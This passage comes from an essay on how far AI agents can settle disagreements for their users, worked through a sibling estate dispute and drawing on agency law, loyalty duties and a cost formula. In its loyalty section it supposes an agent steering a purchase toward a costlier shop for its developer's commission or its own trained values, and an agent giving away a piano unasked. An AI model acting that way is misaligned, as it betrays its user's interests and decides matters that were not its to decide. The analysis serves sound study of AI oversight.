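Earp and colleagues report a suggestion by Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style that suits her better. While the patient can still answer, the P4 would draft her advance directive, the document that records her wishes about future treatment. She would correct and approve the draft, so the prediction would help her give her consent, which it couldn't replace.

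### Whose deal is it?

Agency law covers people who act for others, such as estate agents and lawyers. Its rules differ between countries, and those described here are mainly American. The relationship begins when a principal and an agent agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under her control. The principal keeps the right of control throughout, so she can check the agent's work, give new instructions or end the arrangement.

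Software can't agree to anything, so Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, reject applying these rules directly to AI. They use the rules as a list of problems that developers need to solve. In law, Ana's agent is closer to a tool, like her email program, although courts have settled few of the details.

The rules about authority still help work out what Ana has let the agent do. Actual authority covers her instructions and whatever the agent could reasonably believe they imply. In Desai and Riedl's example, a boss hands an assistant a document, says it must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, and picks up the phone. The assistant pays $150 for a courier when another service costs $75. That was probably within the assistant's authority, because the boss stressed the urgency and set no price limit. Ana's instruction "Get me a sale by March, I'm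 desperate" could similarly justify accepting a lower price than she had in mind.

She can also mislead the other side about what her agent may agree to. If she tells Ben, "My agent speaks for me about the flat," but privately sets a minimum of €290,000, and the agent accepts €280,000, Ben may be entitled to rely on what she told him. Lawyers call this apparent authority. To avoid it, she should also tell Ben the limits of the agent's authority, for example, "My agent can discuss anything, but nothing counts until I sign." If she later withdraws that authority, she needs to tell him.

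Ratification makes an unauthorized deal binding as if Ana had approved it from the start. In general, she must know the important facts and accept the whole deal or none of it. Her behaviour can count as approval. For example, if she collects the dining table the draft gives her, Ben could reasonably conclude that she has accepted the rest.

When the agent makes a mistake, a person or a company has to bear the loss. A human agent who goes beyond their authority may have to pay, but software has no money, and the provider's terms of service will probably disclaim responsibility for errors. Blaming the software is unlikely to help Ana either. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly promised a customer a discount. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had said, but a Canadian tribunal rejected that defence in 2024. Ana would be wise to assume that she will be held to her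 agent's promises too, although one small case about an airline doesn't decide what happens between siblings.

The flat itself has some protection, since selling property usually takes a signed contract, and in many countries a notary. The furniture doesn't.

### Loyalty

A human agent also owes the principal loyalty and must put the principal's interests first. Desai and Riedl argue that training a model to be helpful, harmless and honest doesn't guarantee such loyalty. Suppose a user asks for a record player under $450 and the agent buys one for $350, although another shop sells the same one for $300. The user may be delighted to be under budget, but the agent might have chosen the more expensive shop because the agent's developer earns a commission there, or because the shop's stance on animal cruelty matches values the agent learned in training.

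In *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) want legislation to impose a duty of loyalty on the companies that develop and deploy agents. They don't expect courts to find such a duty in existing agency law, because users have too little direct control over the software. Companies would have to disclose commercial ties, stop agents from steering users towards the company's own products or partners against the user's interests, and use the data they collect only for the user's task unless the user agrees otherwise. Agents would need the user's explicit consent for some high-stakes actions. In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner proposed a bill that would ban agents from benefiting their provider to the user's detriment, but it was still a discussion draft in August.

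The rule about data would matter a great deal to the siblings if one company supplied both agents. Genasci Smith and colleagues give the example of a lawyer who uses information from one client to help another. Ben would similarly benefit if his agent knew about Ana's €600 a month in loan costs.

Disclosure alone wouldn't be enough, they argue, because users can't see the options an agent passed over. Ana, for example, couldn't see a cheaper estate agent that her AI agent didn't mention. But loyalty doesn't guarantee consent either. A perfectly loyal agent could give away the piano in a sincere effort to serve Ana's interests, and she could still say that the decision wasn't the agent's to make.

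### Sorting disagreements

Besides doing nothing, an agent has three options. It can settle a point, which commits Ana without asking her. It can propose terms, recommending a deal to her and waiting for her approval. Or it can only report, passing on offers and facts without recommending anything.

The earlier rule for when to act without asking assumed that a correct guess costs Ana nothing. The objections above suggest adding a term d, for what she loses by not being asked even when the agent is right:

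(1 − p) × L + d < c

As before, p is the chance that the agent is right, L the loss if it's wrong, and c the cost of asking. For an old armchair with p = 0.8, L = €50, d = €1 and c = €20, (1 − p)L + d is €10 + €1 = €11. This is less than c, so the agent can settle the disagreement. For the piano, d might be several hundred euros. Then d alone would exceed c, and the agent should ask even if it's certain to be right (p = 1).

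Ana can reduce d by delegating, since she minds a decision less when she has chosen to hand it over, but she can't reduce Ben's d for him. Some objections also can't be sensibly converted into euros, so the formula is most useful for showing which disputes accuracy can't resolve.

L is small when a mistake is easy to undo. If the agent orders a €400 lamp that the shop will take back for €8 postage, a mistake costs about €8, provided Ana notices in time.

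Whether an agent should settle a disagreement also depends on what the disagreement is about. Sim and colleagues draw on a framework that classifies decisions by their risk, the expertise they need and how subjective they are. They count how hard a decision is to reverse as part of its risk, and call a decision highly subjective when several outcomes could be equally valid. They note that most research on delegating to AI has looked at choices that are less risky or less subjective than end-of-life care. The defaults below are therefore untested judgments based on the arguments so far.

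| The disagreement turns on | Example | Small or easy to undo | Large or hard to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | What rent the flat would fetch | Settle, using a source both sides chose | Propose |
| Taste | Who gets which lamp | Settle | Propose |
| Money | How to split a €180 plumber's bill | Settle within a limit | Propose |
| Moral conviction | Whether to honour their mother's promise of €200 to her carer | Report | Report |

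If the parties' relationship is also at issue, the agent should be one step more cautious and propose instead of settling, or report instead of proposing.

The choice of source can decide a factual disagreement, even though facts look like the safest category for an agent to settle. So Ana and Ben should pick the valuers before either of them has seen a figure.

The promise to the carer involves less money than many things an agent could settle. But if Ana pays because her software predicted she would want to, she has hardly kept her mother's word. Ben may believe the promise was never made, and a €100 compromise would satisfy neither of them. An agent can help by finding the message in which their mother mentioned the promise and showing it to them both.

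### The flat, the price, the date and the piano

| Point | What it turns on | Can they undo it? | Ana's agent may |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to sell | Money, and what the flat means to Ben | No | Report |
| The lowest price | Money and facts about the market | Not after signing | Propose |
| The date | Mostly money | With difficulty | Propose a window, then settle the day |
| The piano | Attachment and family | On paper only | Report |

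**Whether to sell.** The agents could propose an answer if only money were involved. But Ben may not be ready to let go of his mother's home, and an agent that presses him with financial arguments could turn a disagreement into a lasting grievance. The agents can find out the likely rent, what a court-ordered sale would cost, and whether Ben could borrow enough to buy Ana's half. The siblings should have that information when they talk.

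Once the owners have decided to sell the flat, their agents can do most of the work of setting the price. They can collect the valuations and suggest, for example, listing it at €325,000 for eight weeks and then accepting any offer above €305,000. Ana should see what she would receive at each price before she approves the plan.

Delaying the sale from March to September would cost Ana too much to leave to her agent's guess, so the agents should only propose a period for the sale. If both siblings approve the last three weeks of March, the agents can settle the exact day with the buyer and the notary. Ana could lose at most about €420 in loan costs within that period, and she has agreed to that risk.

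Ana's agent should tell her that Ben wants the piano and that his daughter has started lessons, then suggest that she ring him. It shouldn't tell Ben how she feels about playing unless she agrees. Ana might keep the piano and let her niece practise on it, or she might be glad to give it up, but either way Ben will hear the decision from her.

Separating the points like this slows trades between them. Ben's agent has offered a March sale in exchange for the piano. Ana's agent may propose terms on the sale date, but it may only report on the piano. A package should get the most cautious treatment that any part of it requires, so the agent passes the whole offer to Ana without a recommendation. The siblings can still agree to the swap themselves, and the agents can then book the movers and split the bill.
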